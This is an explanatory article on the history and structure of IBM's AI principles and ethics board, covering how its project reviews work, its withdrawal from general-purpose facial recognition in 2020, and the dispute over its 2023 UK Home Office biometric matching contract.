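# IBM's AI Principles and AI Ethics Board: History and Structure

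## What do IBM's AI principles say, and how have they changed?

IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in May 2018. The three commitments concern the purpose of AI, the ownership of data and the openness of the technology. In 2019 IBM gave a mandate to an internal AI Ethics Board, a committee of senior staff that it has since renamed the Responsible Technology Board. The company appears to have reworded the principles in the first half of 2026, and for some months its website carried both the old and new versions.

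IBM sells AI mainly to organizations. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes its customers as government and corporate entities in fields such as financial services, telecommunications and health care. This matters for reading the principles, because IBM makes most of its promises to these clients. The people whose loan applications or medical records the software processes are usually the clients' customers rather than IBM's.

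Published principles, an internal review board and a law can all constrain a company like IBM, but they differ in who can enforce them. The company can rewrite its principles when it likes, and a disappointed reader can do little beyond complain. A review board has more power because it can hold up a particular project, but its members work for the company and answer to its management. A law binds the company whether it agrees or not, and a court or regulator decides what counts as a breach. A principle can also become legally enforceable when a company writes it into its contracts, as IBM says it does with its promises on the use of client data.

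### Origins, 2015 to 2017

Accounts of the principles usually begin with Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics. According to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), she convened 40 colleagues to explore the subject, and their work led to a paper. Green came from an ethics center at Santa Clara University and Lim from the World Economic Forum, and the two organizations had jointly produced a case study of IBM. Both are outsiders, but with ties to IBM, which takes part in several of the Forum's AI initiatives.

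*Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* appeared in September 2016 under the name of Guruduth Banavar, then IBM's chief science officer for what the company called cognitive computing. Banavar argued that people come to trust a machine, such as a cash dispenser, by repeatedly seeing it behave as expected. He proposed that an ethics advisor assess products during development, that companies test them in the field for ethical problems before wide release, and that every AI system include a component that can explain its recommendations. He also imagined an "ethics module" for each system, which developers would adapt to the norms of a profession such as medicine.

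Banavar closed with five commitments on IBM's behalf. The company would set up an internal "Cognitive Ethics Board", create a company-wide curriculum on ethical development, start a research program on ethics and society, join outside initiatives on AI ethics, and hold regular discussions with academics, policymakers and campaigning groups. The board's task was to "discuss, advise and guide". Five years later Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, summarized the case study and gave the same commitment as "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)". The words in parentheses do not appear in the 2016 paper, where IBM promised an advisory body and no more. (Ganapini disclosed that she was collaborating with Rossi's research team at the time.)

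IBM (2024) says it co-founded the Partnership on AI, a coalition for guidance on the technology, in the same year. Its partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, which IBM counted among "its fiercest competitors".

IBM's first set of formal principles followed in January 2017, under the headings of purpose, transparency and skills. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* already describes the purpose of AI as augmenting human intelligence, and predicts that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Under transparency, IBM promised to make clear when and why it applies AI, where the data and expertise behind a system come from, and that clients own their business models and intellectual property. Under skills, it promised to help workers and students prepare for jobs alongside the technology. Ginni Rometty, then chief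 executive, presented the principles. TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* quotes her forecast of "a symbiotic relationship" between people and machines.

### The three principles of 2018

Miranda (2019), in *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily*, dates the Principles for Trust and Transparency to May 2018 and presents them as a restatement of a long-standing position. Much of the text comes from 2017, but IBM rearranged it. IBM moved skills from its own heading to the one on purpose, and made client ownership, previously a single item under transparency, a separate principle. It also removed the forecast about consciousness and the statement that AI systems "will and should remain within human control".

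The purpose principle reads "The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence", and IBM explains "augment" as "not replace". Outsiders could not test this as written, because IBM set no measure of replacement, and the same program may help one clerk work faster while letting an employer do without another. Much of the text under the heading concerns public policy. IBM opposes taxes on automation and asks governments to support retraining and fit education to the skills employers want. The ethics board later tried to make the principle more concrete with a white paper containing case studies and performance indicators, which IBM describes as a way to put the principle into practice.

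The data principle, "Data and insights belong to their creator", has far more practical content. The "creator" is the client, and IBM states that clients own their data and any insights IBM's cloud or AI produces from it. If the client is a bank, the principle gives no ownership to the depositors whose transactions make up the data. IBM promises to use client data only with the client's agreement and only for purposes described in the contract.

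IBM attached unusually specific promises about governments to this principle. It says it has not given client data to any government agency under a bulk surveillance program. It expects a government that wants an enterprise client's data to approach the client directly. If the data are outside that government's jurisdiction, IBM will provide access only through recognized legal channels, such as the treaties under which states help one another gather evidence. It promises to challenge requests that do not follow local law, and to challenge gag orders, which forbid a company to tell its client about a request. It also denies putting backdoors, or hidden means of access, into its products for any government agency, or giving agencies source code or encryption keys to access client data.

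These promises vary in how far anyone outside IBM could check them. A client can read its own contract and sue if IBM breaches it. A researcher could disprove IBM's denial of backdoors by finding one, but no number of inspections could prove the denial true. The gag-order promise is the hardest to verify, because a client can't learn there was anything to contest while the order stands. Court records that later become public may be the only evidence. IBM also keeps some discretion, because it promises to take "appropriate steps" and judges what is appropriate.

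Under its transparency principle, "New technology, including AI systems, must be transparent and explainable", IBM commits to making clear when and for what purpose it applies AI, and to disclosing the major data sources and training methods behind its systems. In 2018, IBM expanded the 2017 text to require that AI used for important decisions be explainable. It also added a passage on bias, which it concedes "can never be fully eliminated" but says it continually tests for. When IBM executives Dobrin and Montgomery restated the principles in 2021, they included the mitigation of harmful bias in the transparency principle itself.

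Disclosure is the easiest of these commitments for outsiders to test, because they can check whether IBM has published the sources of each model's training data. IBM reported in 2025 that Stanford University had recognized Granite, IBM's family of language models, as one of the most transparent in the world. However, a model with well-documented training data can still give answers that nobody can explain.

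None of the three principles rules out a particular customer or use. But IBM invoked them in its corporate responsibility report for 2020, when it opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or any purpose inconsistent with the principles. The 2018 text does not state the first two of those prohibitions.

### The pillars of trust

The principles describe how IBM intends to behave. By 2021 the company had added five "pillars of trust", the properties an AI system should have: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. According to CEDA's *operationalising responsible ai*, the ethics board developed the pillars.

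IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* uses a model that approves mortgages to show how three of the pillars differ. The model is fair if it does not systematically favor any race, ethnicity or gender. It is explainable if the loan officer, the applicant and the regulator can each understand its decisions. It is transparent if someone has documented the assessments of the model, with reasons, and shown them to the people concerned. IBM defines robustness as the ability to handle abnormal inputs and malicious attacks, including attempts to poison the training data, without causing unintended harm. Privacy means collecting only the necessary data, stating their purpose, preventing their use for anything else, and letting consumers choose through clear settings.

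The definitions are more detailed than their one-word labels, but they set no thresholds. IBM defines fairness as "equitable treatment" of individuals or groups without specifying how large a gap between groups would be inequitable. The definitions also overlap, since the entry for explainability begins by requiring AI systems to be transparent. IBM has released open-source toolkits to help developers measure some of these properties, but users must choose the measure and cut-off themselves.

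Rossi did not consider the list complete. *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021) quotes her saying that accountability, human agency and AI's effect on the workforce also matter. She also argued that companies should go beyond what regulation requires, because a lawful act that damages clients' trust is still bad for the company. Like most of the 2018 text, her argument is framed from the client's point of view.

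### The wording of 2026

IBM now presents its principles as one part of a "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework", alongside pillars, "impact dimensions" and governance. The table compares the headings on IBM's framework page with the earlier ones.

| | 2018 principles and original pillars | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence | The purpose of technology is to augment human capabilities |
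| Data | Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology should be based on responsible data governance |
| Openness | New technology, including AI systems, must be transparent and explainable | Technology should be open and transparent |
| Pillars | Explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy | Transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, privacy |
| Impact dimensions | None | Human agency, societal wellbeing, environmental sustainability |

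The date of the change is known only to within a few months. On January 10, 2026, IBM's *Responsible AI* page still listed the old principles and all five pillars, though it already used the ethics board's new name. By June, *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024) described the new framework, and IBM had evidently updated this explainer since first publishing it.

IBM does not appear to have announced the rewording or explained it. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark by Stryker, an editor at IBM, that the framework extends the company's governance of AI to agentic systems (software that carries out tasks with some independence), quantum computing and "future domains". That would explain why "technology" replaced "AI", but the remark does not address the data principle, which changed most in substance.

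In 2018 IBM told clients who owned the data. In its new principle, it calls for "responsible collection, sharing, and use of data" without naming an owner. The framework page has no counterpart to the earlier promises about government requests, gag orders and backdoors. A client's legal position depends mainly on its contract, which a new web page need not change, but it is now much harder to hold IBM to its public statement. In the revised privacy pillar, IBM does give some consideration to people other than clients. It keeps the reference to consumers' data rights and adds respect for copyright and other intellectual property, but drops the earlier calls to collect the minimum of data and offer clear privacy settings.

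The other two principles changed less. The purpose principle no longer contains the words "not replace"; IBM now speaks of enabling people to take on work that adds more value. Explainability is no longer in the principles or a separate pillar, but the transparency pillar still requires that systems "provide explanations and sufficient observability". That pillar also has a new, easily checked requirement that users should be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

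The fairness pillar now also covers "human value alignment", which IBM illustrates with systems that avoid generating hateful content or executing harmful actions. Banavar had already given a section of his 2016 paper to aligning machines with human values. The new fairness text omits the earlier version's calls for diverse development teams and for consulting minority-serving organizations. Robustness now also covers accuracy and the unpredictable behavior of other AI systems.

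Rossi's 2021 list of what the pillars left out included human agency and accountability. Human agency is now one of the impact dimensions, but accountability has not become a heading. Environmental sustainability gets one sentence, where IBM asks that technology be "intentionally efficient" for the sake of long-term value and sustainable growth. The sentence does not mention energy, water or emissions.

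In 2018, IBM made commitments about its own conduct, such as "we will not use client data unless they agree" and "IBM will make clear". The 2026 principles and pillars use "should" throughout to describe what technology ought to be like, but IBM does not promise in them that its own systems will meet those standards.

The full 2018 text, including the promises on encryption and backdoors, was still on IBM's site in July 2026, however, and the page defining the five pillars was still there in September. A lightly updated version of the 2018 principles, which mentions IBM's newer watsonx products, was online in May. In that version, the encryption and backdoor promises are replaced by two items on client agreements and security practices. Those items also appear a few paragraphs earlier, so the omission could equally be a copying error or a decision.

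## How does IBM's AI Ethics Board review a project?

IBM's AI Ethics Board judges whether a project is consistent with the principles. Trained employees called focal points screen projects in each business unit, clear the ones they consider low-risk and send the rest to the board, which can approve a project, attach conditions or refuse it. Nearly all public information about this process comes from IBM staff, who have described only one refusal in any detail.

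### Founding and membership

IBM committed to an ethics board in 2016, but accounts differ on when the board began. IBM says the board "received its mandate in 2019". Reuters, which interviewed ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM in 2021, says IBM founded the committee in 2018.

Both dates may be right. Rossi told ACM ByteCast (2024), a computing podcast, that after joining IBM she started a discussion group across several divisions that grew into a first version of the board. IBM used this early board to define its principles and some outside partnerships, but the members mostly discussed and coordinated. The board began making decisions "a few years later". Since IBM published the principles in May 2018, the early version had probably formed by then, and the 2019 mandate could mark the change of role. But Rossi did not date that change, and it may have come after 2019.

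She explained why in a 2022 Carnegie Council interview, *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* At first the members needed to learn what AI ethics was and how it affected their own work. IBM restructured the board once it wanted decisions that the divisions would adopt.

Rossi and Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was then IBM's chief privacy officer, became co-chairs in 2019. According to Bryant, in *IBM’s CPO ‘on the cutting edge’ of technology in privacy*, Montgomery was secretary to IBM's board of directors in 2015 and moved to the privacy post four years later. The ethics board had about 20 members in 2021, all department leaders. Rossi said IBM chose the top people in each division so that they could carry out the ethics board's decisions there.

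This gives the members authority, but some of them also run the businesses whose projects the board reviews. The members IBM named in its five-year report of November 2024 included the manager of its data and AI software products, as well as executives responsible for sustainability, research and public policy. Jon Lester, a vice president for technology in human resources, wrote in a collection of members' reflections that IBM published for the anniversary that he had presented projects to the board several times before he joined it. His account also shows that the board reviews AI that IBM uses on its own employees as well as AI it sells.

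Green and Lim pointed out in 2021 that a committee of 20 could not examine everything IBM did with AI, since the company had more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries. IBM therefore built several layers around the board.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Advisory Committee | IBM's most senior leaders | Oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance |
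| AI Ethics Board | Leaders from across the company | Sets ethics policy and decides difficult cases |
| Project office | Staff under the chief privacy officer | Helps set the board's agendas, connects the layers and briefs the board on industry trends |
| Focal points | Employees in each business unit, trained in AI ethics | Screen projects and send difficult ones to the board |
| Advocacy network | Volunteers across the company | Promote the principles in their own teams and contribute to the board's working groups |

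Besides reviewing projects, the board oversees ethics training, partnerships with outside organizations, and the methods IBM's developers use to find and reduce bias. One of its first products was a glossary, because Rossi found that staff in different parts of the company were using the same terms with different meanings.

### From proposal to decision

IBM calls the unit of review a "use case", meaning a particular application of a technology for a particular customer or purpose. Suppose an IBM team wants to sell a hospital a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The example is invented, but the steps are those IBM describes.

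The team first takes its proposal to the focal point for its business unit. According to IBM's five-year report, the assessment covers the type of data used to develop the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it could have unintended harmful secondary uses. For the hospital, the data might be past attendance records, which could partly reflect poverty or disability. The users would be receptionists. A harmful secondary use might be to give the least convenient appointments to patients the software rates as unreliable.

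The focal point also considers whether the project complies with privacy law and industry rules and satisfies the five pillars of trust. These criteria come from *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (Reed, 2024), an article on IBM's website that summarizes a case study by the research firm Gartner. Reed adds that focal points can consult the board's earlier cases and a list of use cases that always require its approval. IBM does not appear to have published this list.

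If the risk seems low, the focal point can clear the project without involving the board. Otherwise, the project undergoes a formal risk assessment and goes to the board. Rossi described three possible outcomes in her Carnegie Council interview. The board may accept the proposal as it stands. It may accept it on condition that the contract restricts how the client uses the product; in the hospital example, the contract might let the hospital use the predictions only to send reminders. Or the board may refuse because the technology is not good enough, the use is wrong, or the client's values do not fit IBM's.

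The board considers both the use and the client, so it could approve a program for one customer and refuse the same program to another. In IEEE Spectrum's *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (2025), Rossi similarly said that IBM assesses how a technology is deployed as well as its technical properties. She argued that deployment can "either respect human dignity and agency or undermine it".

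A risky project may never reach the board if a focal point clears it. Rossi described the focal point as the board's representative in the business unit, whereas IBM calls focal points "business unit representatives" in its summary of the Gartner study. Loyalty to the board could conflict with loyalty to the unit when the unit badly wants a sale. In its accounts of the process, IBM does not mention anyone rechecking the cases that focal points clear. Nor does it explain there how the board votes, whether the Policy Advisory Committee can overturn the board's decisions, or how IBM finds out whether a client has kept to the restrictions in its contract.

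### The Integrated Governance Program

The board's reviews are part of a wider compliance system, the Integrated Governance Program. IBM built it by expanding its privacy program to cover AI, so that it could reuse existing processes and systems. This was a natural extension because many AI projects use personal data and would raise privacy questions anyway.

The program includes an "AI Baseline", which IBM compiled with contributions from the board by identifying the principles that recur across AI regulations and voluntary commitments. A company that meets these requirements should have less to change when another law passes. IBM describes this as a move from reacting to each new rule to "continuous compliance". It makes the business units accountable for much of the work and runs the program partly on its own watsonx software. Montgomery (2024) says IBM used the program in creating its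 Granite models.

A compliance program of this kind is good for catching missing documents and breaches of known rules, but it helps less in deciding whether a lawful project would still be wrong for IBM to take on. The board has to make that judgment itself, as it did in the only refusal IBM has explained.

### The fever and face-covering request

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an unnamed client asked IBM to customize its facial-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined. It concluded that manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy, because no photographs would be kept for an AI database.

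The board in effect applied a test of necessity. It accepted that the client had a legitimate aim and asked whether a less intrusive method would achieve it. The project would have affected the privacy of the people whose faces the client scanned, who were not IBM's customers. IBM's 2018 data principle gave such people no ownership of their data, so the board went further than the principle's wording required. The reported objection was to keeping the photographs, so it is less clear what the board would have done with a system that deleted each image at once.

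Reuters reported that IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service "six months later", but this timing is puzzling. IBM made the announcement in June 2020. Six months earlier, in December 2019, the pandemic had not spread beyond China, and a client would not plausibly have wanted such a system yet. If the board considered the request in early spring, the gap was closer to three months. The error doesn't cast much doubt on the refusal, which Montgomery described on the record, but it makes the story weak evidence of whether the refusal influenced IBM's later decision.

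### Other decisions and the missing count

IBM has disclosed little about other cases. In 2021 it told Reuters that the board had begun to discuss implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain. Montgomery said these devices could help people with impaired movement, but that hackers might use them to manipulate thoughts. The discussion concerned future policy, and Reuters reported no decision.

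Google disclosed more in the same article. It said a committee of about 20 people in its cloud business had voted unanimously against a project to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, after rejecting three similar proposals over the previous year. The committee then barred all such work until it could resolve its concerns about discrimination. Google also said another committee had stopped the company from adding 13 planned emotions to an image-analysis tool.

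IBM does not appear to have published how many projects its board has reviewed, approved, restricted or refused. Its five-year report gives figures on training, such as the more than 600 technology suppliers trained in ethics by the end of 2023. The best available evidence on refusals is Rossi's remark that they happen "in some cases".

Even if IBM published a count of refusals, a low number could mean either that the board approves almost anything or that focal points and sales teams abandon bad ideas before the board sees them. Figures for cases at each stage, with a few anonymized examples, would help outsiders tell which.

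### Can an internal board be independent?

Rights activists told Reuters that company ethics committees cannot be truly independent and that competitive pressure limits how open they can be. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe favored external oversight. He said transparent and independent committees might work better than any other solution, but thought them unrealistic. Bill Foster, a US congressman, said a company that gives up profit for a social goal has to answer to its shareholders and may lose business to competitors. He concluded that regulation was necessary.

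IBM favors an internal board partly because its members can change what their divisions do, which outside advisers cannot. Rossi said IBM decided against an external advisory board because it preferred to work with many organizations, such as the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the European Commission, rather than a small, fixed group of advisers. IBM also has a business reason to be careful because, as Rossi said, lost trust is very difficult to regain.

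These are good reasons to have an internal board, but they do not answer the critics. Executives may be well placed to carry out a costly decision but reluctant to make one. IBM's outside partners can influence its general policies, but nothing in Rossi's account suggests that they review individual projects. The argument from trust is weaker for IBM's many confidential contracts, because the public is less likely to learn of a harmful sale. IBM quotes the current co-chairs comparing governance to a car's brakes, which "give us the ability to drive faster". A board that sees its job this way may still refuse projects, but it has an interest in helping them go ahead.

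The first of two outside studies of the arrangement is the 2021 case study by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab calls it "independent", but the lab is a collaboration with IBM, and the Forum also has ties to the company. IBM also supplied the charts in Green and Lim's article about the findings. The study was meant to encourage other organizations to adopt similar practices and to promote discussion of IBM's methods. Green and Lim praised the use of focal points and volunteers, but wrote only that there "might be ways" to measure successes and failures over time. Ganapini, whose summary of the study was also favorable to IBM, argued that private companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight, clear laws and an informed public.

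Gartner's September 2023 case study found that many companies' principles are too abstract for project leaders to apply, and that their legal teams and review boards cannot see how staff use AI. IBM's focal points are a sensible response to both problems. According to Reed, Gartner found that the focal points let IBM review more projects, finish low-risk ones faster and prepare the board better for the rest.

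These benefits all concern the efficiency of the process. None shows that the board stopped harmful projects or that the focal points sent it the right ones. The two summaries on IBM's website describe the framework IBM's managers developed and do not mention Gartner checking a sample of decisions. Gartner also states in a general disclaimer that its research consists of opinions and that it does not endorse the companies it covers. The two studies are useful evidence of how IBM designed its review process, but neither is an audit of it.

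### The board since 2024

IBM still used the name AI Ethics Board in its November 2024 report but had changed it to Responsible Technology Board by January 2026. It does not seem to have announced when it made the change. The board's stated mission now covers "AI and emerging technologies like quantum computing". Its scope has changed less than the new name suggests, because the board was already discussing brain implants in 2021, and its 2024 mission statement mentioned "other technologies" in parentheses. IBM has not explained how reviewing a quantum computing project would differ from reviewing an AI system.

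Montgomery left IBM in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (May 13, 2025) reported that General Motors had hired her as its chief privacy and trust officer. An IBM spokesman confirmed her departure but would not say whether IBM planned to replace her.

By July 2026, IBM's website listed Betsy Greytok as co-chair with Rossi. IBM does not appear to have published the date of her appointment. DataEthics4All, an organization that promotes ethics in data and AI, had earlier described her as vice president of ethics and policy in IBM's Chief Privacy Office, where she worked closely with the board on its principles and policies.

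## Did IBM leave facial recognition?

IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, the best-known decision in which its ethics board has claimed a part. The company gave up a line of products but kept working with the technology. In June 2023 it signed a contract for a platform on which the British government planned to match faces for immigration control and policing. Critics say IBM broke its promise. IBM denies this, and much of the dispute is about what "general purpose" means.

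The term facial recognition covers several tasks. One-to-one matching checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching compares one image with a database to identify the person. Facial analysis estimates characteristics such as age or gender without identifying anyone.

### The pressure on IBM before 2020

IBM sold facial analysis as part of Watson Visual Recognition, an online service that other companies could build into their software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well IBM's service and rival services from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell women from men. Joy Buolamwini worked at MIT and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft.

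They first found that 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017.

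IBM's service misclassified 12.1% of the portraits overall, but the error rate varied widely by skin tone and gender. It was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men (one of 385), 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women (about 94 of 271).

Differences in picture quality between countries do not explain the gap. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was still 33.1% among the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included many people of each skin type. But the audit measured only gender classification. Labeling a woman as a man is a different error from matching an innocent person to a suspect's photograph, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future research.

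*Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up audit published in 2019, retested the same companies in August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's improvement was near the bottom of that range. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, IBM's accuracy for this group rose from 65.3% to 83.5%, so its service still misclassified about one in six of these women.

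One way to reduce such errors is to develop software with more varied faces, which a company must first obtain. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a research dataset of about a million annotated images drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had chosen licenses that allowed reuse, but NBC News reported in March that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use of their faces. Illinois residents sued IBM in early 2020 under a state law that requires written consent before a company collects scans of facial geometry.

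IBM had also faced questions about its work for the police. The Intercept reported in September 2018 that IBM had used footage from New York police cameras to develop video software that could search for people by characteristics including skin color. The police said they had declined the racial and skin-tone search tools. Better accuracy would not have resolved the concern about racial profiling, because a more accurate search by skin color is also more useful for profiling.

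### What Krishna's letter promised

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since April 2020, wrote to Congress on June 8, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. He addressed the letter to Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler, all Democrats who had just introduced a police reform bill (IBM, 2020). He also copied the leaders of both parties.

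Only three sentences of the letter, under the heading on technology, are about facial recognition. Krishna offered IBM's help with policy on police reform, the responsible use of technology, and education. For police reform, he proposed a federal registry of misconduct and changes to qualified immunity, the doctrine that often protects officers from lawsuits for damages. For education, he wanted more technical schools of a type IBM had developed, and federal grants for training outside traditional degrees.

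The sentence that made the news was "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." It is narrower than it first looks. "No longer offers" describes what IBM was selling in June 2020 and contains no explicit promise about later years. Krishna did not define "general purpose", but it most naturally means a ready-made product that customers can put to many uses, like Watson Visual Recognition, and not a system built for one customer. Because he specified "IBM" software, the company could still install face-matching software made by others. The words "or analysis" broaden the sentence to cover the kind of gender classification that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, as well as identification.

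Krishna also wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" certain uses of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition. He listed racial profiling, mass surveillance, abuses of human rights and basic freedoms, and anything else that conflicts with the company's values and published principles. This commitment covers future conduct, and it still applies if IBM uses another company's software. But Krishna did not define mass surveillance or say what IBM would do if it found a customer engaging in it.

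He did not ask for a ban on police use either, and his letter suggests that IBM wanted to keep selling technology to the police. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic law enforcement agencies should use facial recognition, and described AI as a powerful tool that can help them keep citizens safe. He said vendors and users share responsibility for testing AI for bias, especially in law enforcement, and wanted that testing audited and reported. He also encouraged police forces to use body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques".

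### What IBM told reporters

IBM's representatives went further than Krishna when they spoke to the press. *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM told The Verge it would also stop developing and researching the technology. An IBM spokesperson told Consumer Reports that the company would no longer develop, update or sell facial recognition products, though it might continue to work on software that recognizes objects but not people. The magazine's paraphrase of this statement lacks the words "general purpose", and it is unclear whether the spokesperson or the magazine left them out.

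Other reports described exceptions to IBM's exit. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* reported that IBM would "no longer market, sell or update these products" but would support existing clients as needed. Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* quoted a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said IBM would keep some other kinds of recognition, such as a facial scan to authenticate a device. Such a scan is one-to-one matching, which does recognize people, so this exception is hard to reconcile with what Consumer Reports heard.

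The exceptions drew little attention at the time. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called the announcement the boldest move yet by a large technology company against discriminatory use of the technology. Buolamwini commended IBM for leading the industry out of the business. *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) credited her audit with prompting the decision. The audit probably contributed, but Krishna's letter does not mention it, and IBM had reduced the errors two years earlier without leaving the market.

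Amazon and Microsoft announced their own limits within days. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* recounts that Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use. Both limits applied only to police, while IBM's applied to "general purpose" software for any customer. IBM's commitment was broader, but outsiders can more easily tell whether a buyer is a police department than whether software is "general purpose".

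### How much the decision cost, and who made it

IBM did not publish its revenue from facial recognition, so the cost of leaving is uncertain, though it was probably small. Julie Bhusal Sharma, an analyst at Morningstar, described the business as a sliver of the company and told reporters, "I don't think it's going to have much of an impact." Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* cites TechCrunch's suggestion that the technology had been generating little if any revenue. The decision may have been sincere, but it gives little indication of what IBM would do if its principles conflicted with a large and profitable business.

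The claim that the ethics board played a major part comes from its co-chair, Christina Montgomery. She told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that the board "was central in IBM's decision to sunset" the products, citing the risk posed by the technology and the debate in society about its use (Montgomery, 2023, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*).

This is plausible. An IBM representative told Axios in 2020 that the company had made its decisions over a period of months, which would have given the board time to consider the matter. The board had also turned down the request to detect fevers and face coverings early in the pandemic. But "central" could mean anything from proposing the withdrawal to approving a plan the business had already made, and IBM does not appear to have published a record of the board's deliberations. Krishna does not mention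 the board in his letter. Montgomery also gave the example to support her recommendation that other companies set up similar boards, so she had a reason to choose a flattering one.

In the same testimony, she named law enforcement investigations as an especially concerning use of AI. She proposed stricter rules and testing for such uses, in line with IBM's policy of regulating applications rather than the technology itself. Like Krishna, she did not propose that police stop using the technology.

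### The call for export controls

According to Wilding, IBM became more specific in September 2020, describing one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other human rights violations. Wilding also reports that, after the June letter, IBM called for US export controls because governments abroad could use facial recognition "to suppress dissent" or infringe the rights of minorities.

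The export proposal gave the June letter more practical force, since a government can enforce export controls against companies that never signed up to IBM's principles. It also suited IBM after its exit, because the controls would mostly burden rivals still selling the technology. The distinction between kinds of matching proved more awkward for IBM, because critics could judge the company's later work by a standard IBM had set out in its own words.

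### The Home Office contract

In 2019, IBM was already managing the Immigration and Asylum Biometrics System (IABS) for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, borders and policing, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office reviewing bids for biometric system management contract*. The ministry's later procurement documents show that IABS used both face-matching and fingerprint-matching algorithms. Wilding wrote that IBM had "returned to the facial recognition market" in 2023, but IBM had never entirely left that market if it was still managing IABS in June 2020.

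In 2020 IBM also won a £7 million contract connected with the National Law Enforcement Data Service. Biometric Update's *UK awards 84.4M biometric platform tender to IBM* describes the result as a biometric "mega-database" for crime prevention and notes that Privacy International, a campaigning group, considered the service a threat to civil liberties. The contract is weaker evidence of a broken promise than what followed, because a police database can hold biometric records without IBM supplying the software that searches faces.

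The main dispute concerns the Biometrics Matcher Platform. The Home Office (2023) received two bids and concluded the contract with IBM on June 28, 2023, six weeks after Montgomery's testimony. It published the award on July 21, listing the value as £65.66 million excluding tax. Four days later it corrected the value to £54.72 million, because the first figure had included tax. The contract runs for five years, with options to extend it by up to three more. The Home Office added on July 28 that the £54.72 million covers all eight years.

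The ministry divided the work into five stages.

| Stage | Work | Includes face matching? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take over the existing matching platform and a police search that compares fingermarks with stored prints | No |
| 2 | Move the other police fingerprint searches onto the platform | No |
| 3 | Move immigration records from IABS and install a face-matching algorithm | Yes |
| 4 | Add the collections for passports, the EU Settlement Scheme (for EU citizens living in Britain) and a new border system | Yes |
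| 5 | Provide facial matching for law enforcement | Yes |

Face matching was therefore planned from the beginning, although it came after the fingerprint work. The Home Office described the third stage as an "enabler" for facial matching by law enforcement. IBM's job includes hosting the platform, processing the searches and integrating what the Home Office calls "Matching Engine Software". The award notice does not name the company that makes the face algorithm.

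### Did IBM break its promise?

Wilding's investigation, which Liberty Investigates published with The Verge, drew wider attention to the contract. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win it. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honor its earlier statements by no longer selling it.

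IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti replied that the company no longer offers general-purpose facial recognition and does not support its use for mass surveillance, racial profiling or other human rights violations. He said the platform helps police and immigration services identify suspects in a database of fingerprints and photographs. He added that it cannot take in video, which a system would typically need to pick out faces in a crowd.

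The letter's phrase "general purpose" favors IBM. The Home Office platform is a system for one customer, with specified searches and collections of records, and other companies cannot buy it off the shelf. If its face algorithm comes from another supplier, it is also not strictly "IBM facial recognition" software. But this defense succeeds partly because the promise was so weak. Under the same reading, IBM could build a face-matching system for any government, as long as it designed each one separately.

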